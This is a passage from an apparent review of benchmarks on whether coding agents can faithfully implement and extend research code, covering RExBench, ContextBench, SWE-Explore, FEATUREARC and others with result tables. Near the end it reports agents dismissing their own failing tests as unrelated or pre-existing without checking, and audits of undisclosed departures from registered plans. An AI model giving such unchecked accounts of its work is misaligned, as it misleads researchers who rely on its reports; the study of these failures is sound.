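| Code failed with a syntax error | 80.3% | 24.9% |
| Correct on all ten tests | 5.4% | 23.5% |
| Remainder, which apparently ran but returned a wrong result | 14.3% | 51.6% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, on the assumption that the syntax errors include nearly all crashes. On that assumption, the tools made correct functions more than four times as common, but also made functions that ran and gave a wrong answer more than three times as common. The tools included a way to run code, so these changes cannot be attributed to the repository alone. As in SUPER, the models were better at getting rid of crashes than at getting the right result.

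ResearchCodeBench, a set of 212 tasks on implementing new machine learning methods, supports the same conclusion. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 37.3% and that 58.6% of errors were semantic, meaning that the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm. If that share also held for the best model, about 37% of its answers would have been wrong without crashing, roughly as many as were right.

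These studies disagree about whether models understand the papers. Yan and colleagues attribute the largest share of failures to poor comprehension, whereas Xiang and colleagues conclude that models follow the logic but struggle to implement it. Xiang and colleagues base their conclusion on a score of 0.73 out of 1 for how well the steps in a model's code comments, and the links between them, match those in the original. A model can get much of that score by naming the right steps in the right order, even if the code under each comment is wrong. The DPO agent might have scored well despite its one wrong operation, since it included every step.

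*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a researcher's feedback helps. The benchmark has 102 tasks set in the repositories of published papers. Its tests run at least 80% of the original code and compare the results with the new code's under the same random seed. After each failed attempt, a language model with access to the original code plays the researcher and gives feedback, for up to ten rounds.

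| Feedback to GPT-5 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Only that the run failed, with the log available | 29.4% |
| A short description of the error | 45.1% |
| An explanation of why it happened | 55.9% |
| Instructions in words for fixing it | 63.7% |
| The correct code | 71.6% |

Only 11% of GPT-5's errors were syntax or runtime errors, while 34% came from misreading the paper or the instructions and 50% from missing knowledge or context. A researcher might be able to explain a misreading, but would have to notice it first. The benchmark's tests exposed the errors, but a researcher who asks for a new function has no original to test it against, so a function that runs might get no feedback at all.

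### What masking makes easier

Masked-function tasks leave out much of the work of modifying an experiment. The agent knows which function to write, its inputs and its expected output. The surrounding code is correct and already calls the function, so the agent's edit is less likely to have no effect.

Kim and colleagues found that agents could often infer a missing function from other functions, and that they tended to imitate nearby code more than they followed the paper. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the 85 tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. A high score with one function missing is therefore only weak evidence that an agent can implement a method from its description. The paper helped more as more functions were removed, and with four missing, the agent solved no tasks without it.

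Pass rates also fell sharply as the gaps grew.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Expected if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

The last column is the square of the first, the rate expected if an agent had to succeed twice at a task it usually fails. This explains most of the drop, although all four models did somewhat worse. With five functions missing, most models passed almost nothing. PaperBench is the extreme case, in which agents write the whole codebase themselves.

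Memorisation is another problem, because the original functions are public. Xiang and colleagues used papers from 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen the code in training, but models released since then may well have seen it. Newer models would almost certainly score higher, but it would be hard to tell how much of the gain came from skill rather than memorisation. RExBench avoids this problem by asking for extensions whose solutions are not public. Models can still get public code wrong, as o4-mini did with the DPO code, which had been public well before the test.

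Developers now also train models to restore functions removed from existing code. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such method, in which a filter marks an example infeasible if the function depends on uncommon outside libraries, external conventions or unexplained constants that the visible code does not reveal. The filter makes sense for training, but research code has many such constants and conventions. This training may therefore improve agents at the parts of a function that they can infer from the surrounding code, and do less for the parts that only the paper specifies.

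### Repairs inside scientific software

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026), a newer benchmark, has agents repair or extend scientific software instead of filling in a missing function. Its 119 tasks come from 98 repositories in 20 fields, with chemistry and materials science the largest. Some tasks start from a known bug, others from an unexplained anomaly in the results, and the rest from a missing connection between parts of a program. One task concerns bedtools, a program for comparing regions of a genome. Its statistical test needs a count of all the regions in a database, but the program could stop counting when the other input file ran out and still print a result.

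Agents could see some tests while they worked, but others were hidden. Claude Opus 5, the best of the eight agents tested in August 2026, passed 96.6% of the visible tests and 75.1% of the hidden ones on average. It passed every hidden test on only 47.9% of tasks. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did far better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, and fully solved 40.3% and 42.0% of tasks, respectively.

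The hidden tests also measure separately whether agents make the requested repair and whether they preserve existing behaviour. All eight agents kept about 95% to 98% of the previously passing tests working, but fixed only 38% to 70% of the failing ones. The preservation figures are somewhat inflated because a task with no previously passing tests counts as a perfect score, and the tests cannot detect unrequested changes to behaviour they do not cover.

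Xu and colleagues sorted Opus 5's failures by cause. Of the 58 scientific failures, 24 came from a wrong or incomplete scientific concept, 21 from a repair that fixed one part of the program but not the parts connected to it, and 11 from a fix that worked only for the case the agent had seen. In the other two, the agent fixed a symptom without tracing its cause. A masked-function benchmark would miss most of the 21 partial repairs, because the connections between parts already work in its programs.

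The researchers also tested whether scientific guidance helps, using the 91 tasks from which they could remove it. The guidance included equations, expected properties and expert diagnoses. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 21 tasks with it and 15 without, but GPT-5.6-sol solved 29 with it and 33 without. Neither difference is large enough to be strong evidence. With guidance, GPT-5.6-sol sometimes seemed to accept the supplied explanation too early or make a broader repair than the task needed. The omitted details that helped DeepSeek-V3 in SciReplicate-Bench were more specific, since they described what the original code did. A researcher who wants a function to match a paper may therefore gain more by listing exact settings and conventions than by explaining the theory.

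## Can agents add a new experiment to published code?

An agent adding a new experiment must work out which files the change affects, whereas a missing function's location and expected output are already known to an agent restoring it. The new experiment's code must also run from start to finish and produce results that nobody has published. RExBench, which Edwards and colleagues published at ACL 2026, a leading language processing conference, tests this with twelve extensions of existing papers. The researchers wrote the extensions themselves and kept their solutions private.

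### How RExBench built its extensions

Some of the extensions swap in another model, and others change the data, the algorithm or the evaluation. One builds on a study of a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The original researchers trained a probe, a small model that predicts the colour of the piece on each square from the network's internal activity. In the extension, the agent has to train a probe that distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

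For each task, an expert with at least a PhD student's knowledge of the field first confirmed that the original code reproduced the paper's results. The expert then wrote the extension, recorded its results and wrote the instruction. At least one other researcher checked the solution. The benchmark includes only extensions whose reference solution gave repeatable results and ran in under 12 hours on one GPU.

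The instructions left the planning to the agent but specified details that could change the results, such as which library function to use for a correlation. They also supplied any settings missing from both the paper and the README. This makes the scoring fairer, but it removes many of the unstated choices that lead to silent deviations. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that a real researcher's request would usually be much vaguer.

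The builders stored the reference solutions on Bitbucket because developers have used code from GitHub to train language models. The builders ran the agents' patches on their own servers, which the agents could not access. They applied each patch to a fresh copy of the repository in a container with fixed packages, on the same hardware as the reference run and, where possible, with fixed random seeds.

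Two of the twelve ideas, the extensions for Othello and COGS, had already been published in later papers. The COGS extension retrains a model without early stopping. No public code implemented either idea as an edit to the original repository, but descriptions of both could have been in the models' training data. These were also the easiest tasks. The four best models in OpenHands solved them in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 200 runs on the other ten tasks. Both needed little new code, so it is unclear from these results whether familiarity helped.

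Every agent attempted each task five times, for 60 runs in total. Edwards and colleagues measured execution success, final success and file recall. File recall is the fraction of the files changed by the expert that the agent also changed. If the expert changed four files and the agent changed one of those and three others, file recall is 25%. The extra files do not lower the score, so file recall does not measure over-editing.

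### One task from instruction to score

The WinoDict task builds on a test of whether language models can learn a new word from its definition. The test uses puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", where "it" means the trophy. It replaces the key word, here "large", with an invented one and adds a definition of the new word.

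The extension replaces the key word with an existing English word, so the model has to ignore a meaning it already knows. The hypothesis is that this is harder than learning an invented word, and that it may depend on how common the existing word is. The agent receives the paper, the repository and an instruction with these steps:

1. Build three groups of replacement words from lists ranked by frequency. One group has the most common 20% of nouns, verbs and adverbs, another has the rarest 20%, and the last has all of them. For adjectives, the cut-off is 35%.
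2. Replace each key word with a word of the same part of speech, in the right form. A past-tense verb needs a past-tense replacement.
3. Test the model gemma-2-9b on the new puzzles, with five worked examples in the prompt and the definition at the end.
4. Save one results file per group, and write a script called run_final.sh that does everything without further input.

The instruction also tells the agent to "keep all aspects of the original repository unchanged unless explicitly specified above". The agent edits the code and stops. The evaluation server then applies the patch, runs the script and compares the three results files with the reference results. The reference solution takes about half an hour on an A100 GPU.

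An agent's script could run without crashing and still fail this task. The lists run from the most common word to the rarest, so an agent that reads them from the wrong end will swap two of the groups. An agent that skips the inflection step will produce ungrammatical puzzles, and gemma-2-9b will still answer them. In OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet's script finished in all five runs and gave the right results in three. Claude Opus 4.5's script also finished in all five runs but gave the right results in only two.

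### When a no-effect edit would pass

The replacement words in WinoDict are sampled at random, so an agent's result must fall within the usual margin of two standard deviations either side of the mean of five reference runs. Tasks without such variation require an exact match.

An edit that has no effect produces the baseline score, apart from the usual variation between runs, so it passes if that score falls inside the accepted range. Let *d* be the true effect of the extension divided by the standard deviation *s* of the reference runs. If baseline runs vary as much as reference runs and both follow a normal distribution, the chance of passing is about Φ(2 − *d*) − Φ(−2 − *d*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

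| True effect of the extension | Chance that a no-effect edit passes |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% |
| 2 standard deviations | 50% |
| 3 standard deviations | 16% |
| 4 standard deviations | 2% |

In the message-classifier example, the weighted loss raises accuracy by 2.0 points and the standard deviation is 0.3, so *d* is 6.7 and an edit that had no effect would almost never pass. If the weighted loss raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, the accepted range would be 79.9% to 81.1%, and an agent that left the old loss in use would pass about 63% of the time.

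The test is thus weakest when the researcher's idea makes little difference. In WinoDict, an agent that left the invented words in place would get three nearly identical scores, which would pass only if existing words were about as easy to learn as invented ones. Edwards and colleagues say their ranges are very narrow and they saw no incorrect solution pass. This is plausible, since many of the extensions change the model or the data and probably shift the scores a lot. It is less reassuring for small changes to a training method, where a real effect is often about as large as the variation between runs.

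The range could also reject correct solutions. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If correct runs were independent draws from a normal distribution, about one in seven would fall outside the range. But the researchers saw no correct solution fail either, perhaps because they fixed the random seeds where they could.

### How often agents succeeded

The main experiment covered six models in each of the two harnesses, and the researchers later added Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the four best models in OpenHands.

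| Model | Execution success | Final success | File recall | Final success with location hints | Final success with step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 27% | 71% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 27% | 76% | 37% | 43% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 33% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 42% | 72% | 62% | 50% |

Even the best agent failed most of the time. The gaps between models are small, with Opus 4.5 succeeding in only five more runs than Claude 4 Sonnet. The figures for Opus 4.5 are also slightly inconsistent. On one task, the paper reports that three of five runs were correct but that none finished without an error. If the first number is wrong, Opus 4.5's final success rate was 37%. If the second is wrong, its execution success rate was at least 75%.

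GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet each finished about 21 of 60 runs with the wrong result, and the researchers traced many of the harder cases to over-editing. The gap between runs that finished and runs that were correct was wider in aider, where models had only two turns. GPT-5's code finished in 25 of 60 runs there but was correct in only one.

Finding the right files was not the main obstacle. In aider, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 80% of the files the expert changed but had a final success rate of only 13%. On VariErr-NLI, a task about errors in annotated data, all four models in the table changed every file the expert had changed, and none got the right result.

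Agents also succeeded when they edited few or none of the files the expert edited. On WinoDict, Claude 4 Sonnet's file recall was 25%, yet three of its five runs were correct. On the instruction-tuning task, its file recall was 0%, and two runs were correct. An agent can write a new script that does the same job as the expert's edits, so low file recall may only mean that the agent chose a different design.

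One task that may be an exception asked agents to rerun an existing study of reasoning with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. Even with the most detailed hints, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each changed 40% of the expert's files, and all 15 of their runs finished but gave the wrong result. The agents may have missed places that also needed changing, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

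### What hints changed

The researchers gave agents two levels of hints, partly to check that the tasks were possible. Location hints gave the function to edit, a section of the README to look at, or a value that was hard to find. Step-by-step hints added a breakdown of the reference solution.

Opus 4.5 gained the most from location hints, rising from 42% to 62%. Much of this gain came from one task, which asked agents to test a model that handles both images and text. All five of Opus 4.5's runs on that task crashed without hints, and all five were correct with location hints. For this task at least, the agent lacked a fact about the repository or environment that a person could supply in a sentence or two.

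Step-by-step hints helped less consistently. When Opus 4.5 received them for the same task, all five runs still finished, but none was correct. On Othello, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from five correct runs to five that finished with the wrong result. The hint named a helper function, which the model used incorrectly. With less guidance, it had written equivalent code itself. Claude 4 Sonnet followed the same hint and succeeded every time, so the hint was not misleading. A more detailed request can therefore push an agent away from an approach it could carry out, and nothing in the run will show it.

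No agent solved VariErr-NLI or the Llama task at any hint level, in 210 attempts per task. Experts solved both, but the tasks may depend on details that even the hints left out.

### Larger edits and the ban on running code

Edwards and colleagues used a regression to test whether four factors make a task harder: the number of lines the expert changed, the number of files in the repository, the repository's popularity on GitHub and the paper's citation count. Only larger edits clearly lowered success (β = −0.038, *p* < 0.01). Popularity had a statistically significant but negligible effect.

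The regression allows for differences between models but not for repeated runs on the same task. It has only twelve edit sizes to compare, one per task, so the *p*-value understates the uncertainty. Some tasks also don't fit the pattern. The researchers measured how many independent paths each reference solution added to the code, which closely tracked the number of changed lines. The task on images and text added only one path, but Opus 4.5 in OpenHands never solved it without hints. An extension of Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model explore several lines of reasoning, added 18, yet the same agent solved it every time.

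The most serious limitation of all these scores is that agents could not run Python, so they could not test their changes. Missing files and invalid values caused most of Opus 4.5's crashes across the two harnesses, and a short trial run would probably have exposed many of them. The researchers recommend giving agents somewhere to run small pieces of code.

An agent that can run its code would almost certainly crash less often. It would probably also succeed more often, but by a smaller margin, because a trial run can show that code runs without crashing but not that it implements the request. When Kim and colleagues let agents debug masked functions, about one run in ten went from a crash to a wrong result.

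Scores for newer models are scarce. Edwards and colleagues have made COGS and Othello available through Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each task in both Harbor and the original set-up. It succeeded in every run except one on COGS in the original set-up. These results are of little use for measuring progress, because the test was meant to check that the two set-ups agree and Claude 4 Sonnet had already solved both tasks in every run. Opus 4.5 appears to be the newest model with published scores on all twelve tasks. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and today's agents would probably do much better than 42%.

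### Continuing an unfinished project

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave seven newer models a related test of 75 tasks from researchers' own sessions with AI agents. Each task starts with a real request made partway through a project, such as repairing a training script or adding a table to a paper. The agent gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten on average, and the project's files as they stood at that point, including failed attempts and outdated versions. In 65% of tasks, an agent had produced some of those files.

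The starting code is therefore often less reliable than a published repository. Of the 75 tasks, 32 involve work on code. A language model grades each task against a hidden checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items. Any valid solution can pass, so the agent does not have to match one expert's number.

GPT-6.1-Sol passed every item in 66.2% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%. The other five models ranged from 25.8% to 39.6%. On average, the seven models passed 80% to 93% of individual items, so a typical failed run was nearly complete, with one or two faults. Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items.

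Lin and colleagues then rescored three models that looked equally good on the explicit request. The narrower score counts only the requested deliverables and general professional standards. The wider score also counts requirements the agent had to carry over from earlier requests or infer from the project's files.

| Model | Passed everything in the narrower score | Passed everything in the wider score |
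|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

Adding a requirement can only lower a score like this, but the size of the drop matters. In 29% to 41% of runs, the agent did what the latest request asked, but the code failed a requirement the project already had. These failures resemble a patch that makes the requested change but breaks something it should have preserved, except that some of the agents may have inherited the fault instead of causing it.

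One task shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. A researcher was reproducing CylindFormer, a method that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene. The official repository contained only a README, so the project used code reconstructed from the paper. Training had started, but part of the loss stayed at zero, and each step took about 28 seconds. The researcher asked an agent to repair the training while keeping the method consistent with the paper.

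Lin and colleagues compared two repairs. After both, training resumed with a nonzero loss and the model's parameters changed, but one repair passed all 20 checks and the other passed 16. The weaker repair, for example, used the squared distance between two feature vectors where the paper uses the distance itself, but kept the paper's thresholds of 0.1 and 1.4. As a result, the loss would stop pulling matching features together at a distance of 0.32 instead of 0.1, and stop pushing other features apart at 1.18 instead of 1.4. The weaker repair also used one overlap measurement instead of two to label the training pairs.

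The researchers do not say whether the weaker repair introduced these departures or kept them. They also did not measure whether the departures reduced the final accuracy. Still, both repairs would have looked successful in the training log.

A language model judged the work behind all of these scores. Two other models judged a subset of the same work and agreed on 92.8% of items. In nine out of ten disagreements, DeepSeek's model failed an item that Qwen's model passed. One changed verdict can turn a fully correct run into a failure, so the strict scores depend on how harsh the judge is. GPT-6.1-Sol used a different harness from the other models.

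### New experiments written beside the code

*RTASTE* (Kanke, October 2026) comes closest to auditing faithfulness directly. Six models proposed small follow-up experiments to seven recent papers on language processing. For each experiment, the model wrote a registration, a plan that fixed the hypothesis, the method, the statistic to report and the threshold it had to pass. Another agent, running Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, then implemented the plan.

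The implementing agent received the paper and its code, with instructions to treat that code as read-only and put new code elsewhere. Unlike the agents in RExBench, it could run its code, on a machine with one GPU for up to 45 minutes. If part of the plan was impossible, it had to make the smallest change that kept the question the same and report the change.

Kanke deleted the submitted results and reran each experiment on a new machine. Three models then audited the plan, the code, the agent's notes and the new output. They had to list every departure from the plan, whether or not the agent had reported it, and judge whether it could have changed the result. An experiment counted as unfaithful if a departure plausibly changed the reported value or the question. The auditors also judged whether the evidence was valid, for example whether the reported number came from real model outputs.

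Of 415 registered experiments, 412 ran and produced a number. A majority of auditors judged 369 of these (90%) both faithful and valid. The auditors rejected 18% of the experiments that Opus 5.5 implemented and 3% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol implemented, but the two models did not implement the same experiments.

The other 43 experiments ran to the end but failed the audit, and the true number of unsound experiments may be somewhat higher. To test the auditors, Kanke had another model plant one defect in each of ten finished experiments and rewrite the notes to leave it out. The auditors caught eight of the ten and wrongly flagged none of the originals. If they also missed a fifth of real defects, about 54 of the 412 experiments would be unsound. Ten planted defects from a single paper are too few for a precise estimate, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

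The auditors often disagreed about faithfulness. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between pairs of auditors was 0.09 to 0.32 for faithfulness and 0.44 to 0.66 for validity. Low values are partly expected when nearly every experiment passes, but they also suggest that models agree more easily on whether a number is real than on whether it answers the registered question. Two of the three auditors were the same models that had implemented the experiments, and no person checked the auditors' verdicts.

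The 90% is not comparable with Opus 4.5's 42% on RExBench. The newer agents could test their code, the experiments were small, and each plan had to be complete enough for an engineer to follow without anything else from its writer. An auditor also accepts any reasonable implementation, whereas on RExBench the result has to match the expert's. The newer agents wrote new code beside the published code, so they did not risk breaking it. Kanke does not report how often they copied or imported the published code, so it is unclear whether having that code made their experiments more faithful.

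## How much of an unfamiliar codebase do agents read and understand?

An agent can edit the right function and still run the wrong experiment, because code in other files determines whether and how that function runs. To avoid this, the agent has to read parts of the repository that the user didn't mention in the request.

### Why a small edit depends on distant code

Suppose the message classifier's loss function has an option called "weighted", which is off by default. An agent tries to switch it on by changing the default inside the function. But the training script reads "weighted: false" from a configuration file and passes that value to the function. This overrides the new default, so the experiment still runs with the old loss.

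A wrapper can have the same effect. It stands in for an existing function, for example to add caching or multi-GPU support. If the program swaps in a faster version of the loss when it starts, editing the original changes nothing. Agents sometimes create such substitutions themselves. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for machine learning research agents, makes some files read-only and tells agents to work around them with a wrapper, a configuration flag or an adapter module. Anyone who later reads those files will see the old behaviour, which the experiment no longer follows.

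Duplicated code causes a different problem. Suppose the training and evaluation scripts each have their own function for cleaning messages, and a researcher asks for all text in lower case. An agent that edits only the training copy will train the classifier on lower-case text and test it on text with capitals. Accuracy will probably fall, and the researcher may conclude that lower-casing hurts. The change in score shows that the edit had an effect, but nothing in the output points to the unedited copy.

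### How agents search a repository

Agents usually list the files, search for words from the request, and open whatever looks relevant, often reading only part of a file. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) covers 15,389 runs of agents working on a command line. In 95.8% of them, the agent began by inspecting its environment. The inspection commands were mostly for listing directories (34.1%) and displaying files (31.3%). When making changes, agents most often wrote out a whole file (29.2% of action commands) and rarely used the in-place editing tool sed (2.2%). Many of those files were probably new, but an agent that overwrites an existing file after reading only part of it can delete code it never saw.

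Each of these steps can miss something. A listing shows only names, and *RepoMirage* (2026), a study of how agents reason about repositories, does not count a file as accessed if the agent has only listed it. A text search finds only the words the agent searches for. Searching the classifier's code for "loss" would find the loss function but might miss a start-up line that replaces it with something called "fast_ce". An excerpt shows only the top of a file or the lines around a match, so it may leave out an important exception further down.

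Some harnesses offer a search tool that returns matching snippets. According to *RepoNav* (2026), these tools usually return a flat list, while an agent using shell commands has to work out the repository's structure from raw output. Either way, the agent gets little help choosing between similar functions once it has reached the right file.

*ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents find and use code, includes a repair of Django in which an agent stopped searching too early. Django, a Python web framework, was ignoring a time-zone setting for several database systems. The agent, running in OpenHands, searched for a function that only the MySQL code used, and the results kept its attention there. It did not inspect the SQLite and Oracle folders, although they had appeared in its directory listing. It could not run MySQL, so it reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it then fixed only the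 MySQL code. An agent could overlook a second copy of the preprocessing in the same way.

Agents have made similar mistakes in research code. SUPER found that agents often skipped the relevant code, and about one in seven LMR-Bench failures came from agents not finding or using code in other files.

### Right files, missing lines

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents find before they start writing a fix. The benchmark has 848 issues (reported bugs and requests) from 203 open-source projects, most of them in Python. For each issue, the researchers had logs of at least two successful repairs by strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They defined the relevant code as the lines that every successful run had read, plus a few passages that only some runs had read but that a language model picked as essential, and they checked the results by hand. The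 relevant code averaged 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, in repositories averaging 180,000 lines.

The agents had to return the five regions of code they considered most relevant. The table shows the share of relevant files that appeared in their selections and the share of relevant lines those selections covered. Mini-SWE-Agent is a minimal harness in which the model acts by running shell commands.

| Model | Harness | Relevant files found | Relevant lines covered |
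|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 65.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 64.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 53.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 50.9% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mini-SWE-Agent | 36.9% | 5.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 34.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Code | 66.7% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 64.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenHands | 64.5% | 17.9% |
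| GPT-5.4 | AweAgent | 68.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | CoSIL | 54.4% | 78.8% |

The number of files the agent found depended heavily on the model but little on the harness, except when the harness was CoSIL, a research system that follows the links between functions.

The line figures exaggerate how much the agents overlooked. They describe a shortlist of five regions, and an agent may have read much more. The set of relevant lines is also broad, since it can include a whole file if every successful run displayed it. In one issue, a function in the machine learning library scikit-learn gave a corrupted score when its inputs grew too large. The relevant code was 26 lines in two files. All five general-purpose agents found both files but covered only 13 or 15 lines. The lines they missed came after the one that needed fixing, so missing them probably did no harm.

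In other cases, the missing lines did seem to matter. Zhang and colleagues tested a coding agent on 150 issues, letting it see only the regions that each system had selected. The agent fixed 59.7% of the issues with the reference regions, 59.3% with CoSIL's selections, and only 41% to 50% with the general-purpose agents' selections. CoSIL did this well partly because it returned whole files, and 47% of its regions contained nothing relevant.

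The study also varied how much of the reference code the agent could see. On easier issues, few repairs succeeded when the agent saw half of the relevant regions or less, but the success rate jumped when that share rose from half to three quarters. Irrelevant code did little harm once most of the relevant code was visible. On harder issues, the amount of context mattered less. An agent that has read half of the code it needs may therefore do barely better than one that has read almost none, yet it will still produce a patch, and in a research repository that patch may well run.

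### Do better search tools help?

*ContextBench* uses a stricter definition of relevant code. For 1,136 issues in 66 repositories, experts started from the known fix and traced the code it depended on. To check that this selection was sufficient, the builders gave only that code to a model such as GPT-5 and saw whether any of five attempts passed the project's tests. If none did, more experts annotated the issue independently, then agreed on a final version. The experts also removed redundant code. The selected code averages about 460 lines per issue, less than a third of the SWE-Explore average.

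The benchmark logs all the code an agent inspects and requires the agent to list the code it relied on before submitting its fix. The table compares GPT-5's final lists in five harnesses with the experts' selections, on a subset of 500 issues.

| Harness | How it finds code | Relevant files listed | Relevant lines listed | Share of listed lines that were relevant | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
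| mini-SWE-agent | Basic shell commands | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Search by similarity of meaning | 60.9% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Specialised file-viewing tools | 72.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Specialised file-viewing tools | 73.3% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Graph of the repository | 71.7% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

The simple harness covered more of the relevant lines than any of the four elaborate ones, although three of those found more of the relevant files. The builders conclude that current harnesses may be over-engineered for finding code. That seems fair, but the three that found more files also fixed slightly more issues than the simple harness. Prometheus fixed 20 more, possibly because of its search or another part of its design.

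Even the best of these lists omitted about 40% of the lines that experts considered necessary. This is probably a better estimate of how much agents miss than SWE-Explore's much larger gap, because the target is smaller and the agents could list any number of regions.

Models also differed in how they read. GPT-5 took about six reading steps per issue and read 119 lines per step, or roughly 700 lines in total. Devstral 2, an open model from Mistral, took 22 steps of 12 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 14 steps of 30 lines and fixed the most issues (53.0%). With only four models, it is hard to say whether its reading pattern contributed to this result.

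Agents did not list all the relevant code they had seen. GPT-5 omitted 18% of it from its final lists, Sonnet 4.5 omitted 20%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43% and Devstral 2 44%. An agent might use code without listing it, so these figures are only a rough measure of what it ignored. Still, the fact that an agent opened the configuration file is weak evidence that it took the settings into account.

### Errors that agents read past

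*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether agents notice errors in code they have already worked on. Ten agents each built 73 features in existing repositories, with two to ten stages per feature. After the first stage, they extended their own earlier code without being told whether it had passed its hidden tests. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%.

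Early errors often led to later failures. After a successful stage, agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after a failed one. Some of this gap could arise because weaker agents and harder features produce more failures at every stage, but it was nearly as large among agents working on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%). Inherited errors contributed to 72.9% of failures in later stages.

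In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Three language models labelled the logs to produce this figure, and a human reviewer agreed with them on 56 of 60 sampled stages. More than half of the files the agents changed in later stages were files they had changed before, so they were still working in their old code. They noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so noticing errors seems to have been a larger obstacle than repairing them.

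Agents also tended to explain away failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages where the last test the agent ran on its own work failed, the agent described the failure as unrelated to its work or already present. It had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of the 321. Some of the unchecked explanations were probably correct, because 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, not far below the 52.7% for stages that ended with a passing test.

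The errors in this study were in the agents' own code, and agents may be better or worse at spotting flaws in someone else's. Their habit of explaining failures without checking seems likely to carry over. For example, an agent that gets an implausible score from a modified experiment could blame the published code without running the baseline to see whether that code was responsible.

### What carries over to research code

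All three benchmarks use general software. Agents search research repositories with the same tools, so they probably leave similar gaps. Research repositories are often much smaller than the ones in these studies, so an agent can sometimes read everything between the raw data and the final score. But research repositories also tend to be obscure and have few tests.

Agents rely partly on having seen popular projects before. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changed how the repositories in a standard set of software repair tasks looked, without changing what the code did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents also took more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository and locating the right code. When agents only had to answer questions about repositories, scores fell by less than five points, but the agents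 took 18% to 43% more actions. Scores on well-known software therefore probably overstate how well agents find their way around a little-known research project.

The shortage of tests makes it harder to notice when an agent has missed something. In another ContextBench case, an agent working on a popular Python library read only some of the methods of a class it relied on, and its patch failed 26 tests. In a research repository without tests, the same gap in reading might have shown up only as a slightly different score. The agent's own tests would be unlikely to catch the mistake.

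For faithfulness, it would be most useful to measure whether an agent can tell what else its edit affects. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) includes a task that shows a system one change and asks it to find the other files affected. The classifier's evaluation script would be such a file. However, the benchmark covers general coding work and scores whole files, so a system could name the right file without knowing which setting or function in it needs attention.

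Few studies seem to directly test how well agents understand research code. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) describes a system that analyses a scientific codebase called IPPL in advance and then answers questions about it. With a nine-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.795 out of 1 on 100 questions. Small models did better with this system than when they searched the code through Claude Code, which suggests that analysing code in advance can make up for some weakness in searching. But the test covers only one codebase and small models, and its questions do not require any edits. The system must also repeat its resource-intensive analysis whenever the code changes, so it is a poor fit for an agent that is modifying an experiment.

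## How does a modified experiment go wrong without crashing?

An agent that overlooks a configuration file or a second copy of a function will often still produce an experiment that runs and prints a score. RExBench examines these errors most closely, through a manual review of runs that finished but were incorrect.

### Errors in runs that finished

Edwards and colleagues could identify crashes automatically from the logs, but when a run finished with the wrong result, someone had to review everything the agent had changed. Because this took far more work, they examined these runs only for the two best agents in their main experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 in OpenHands.

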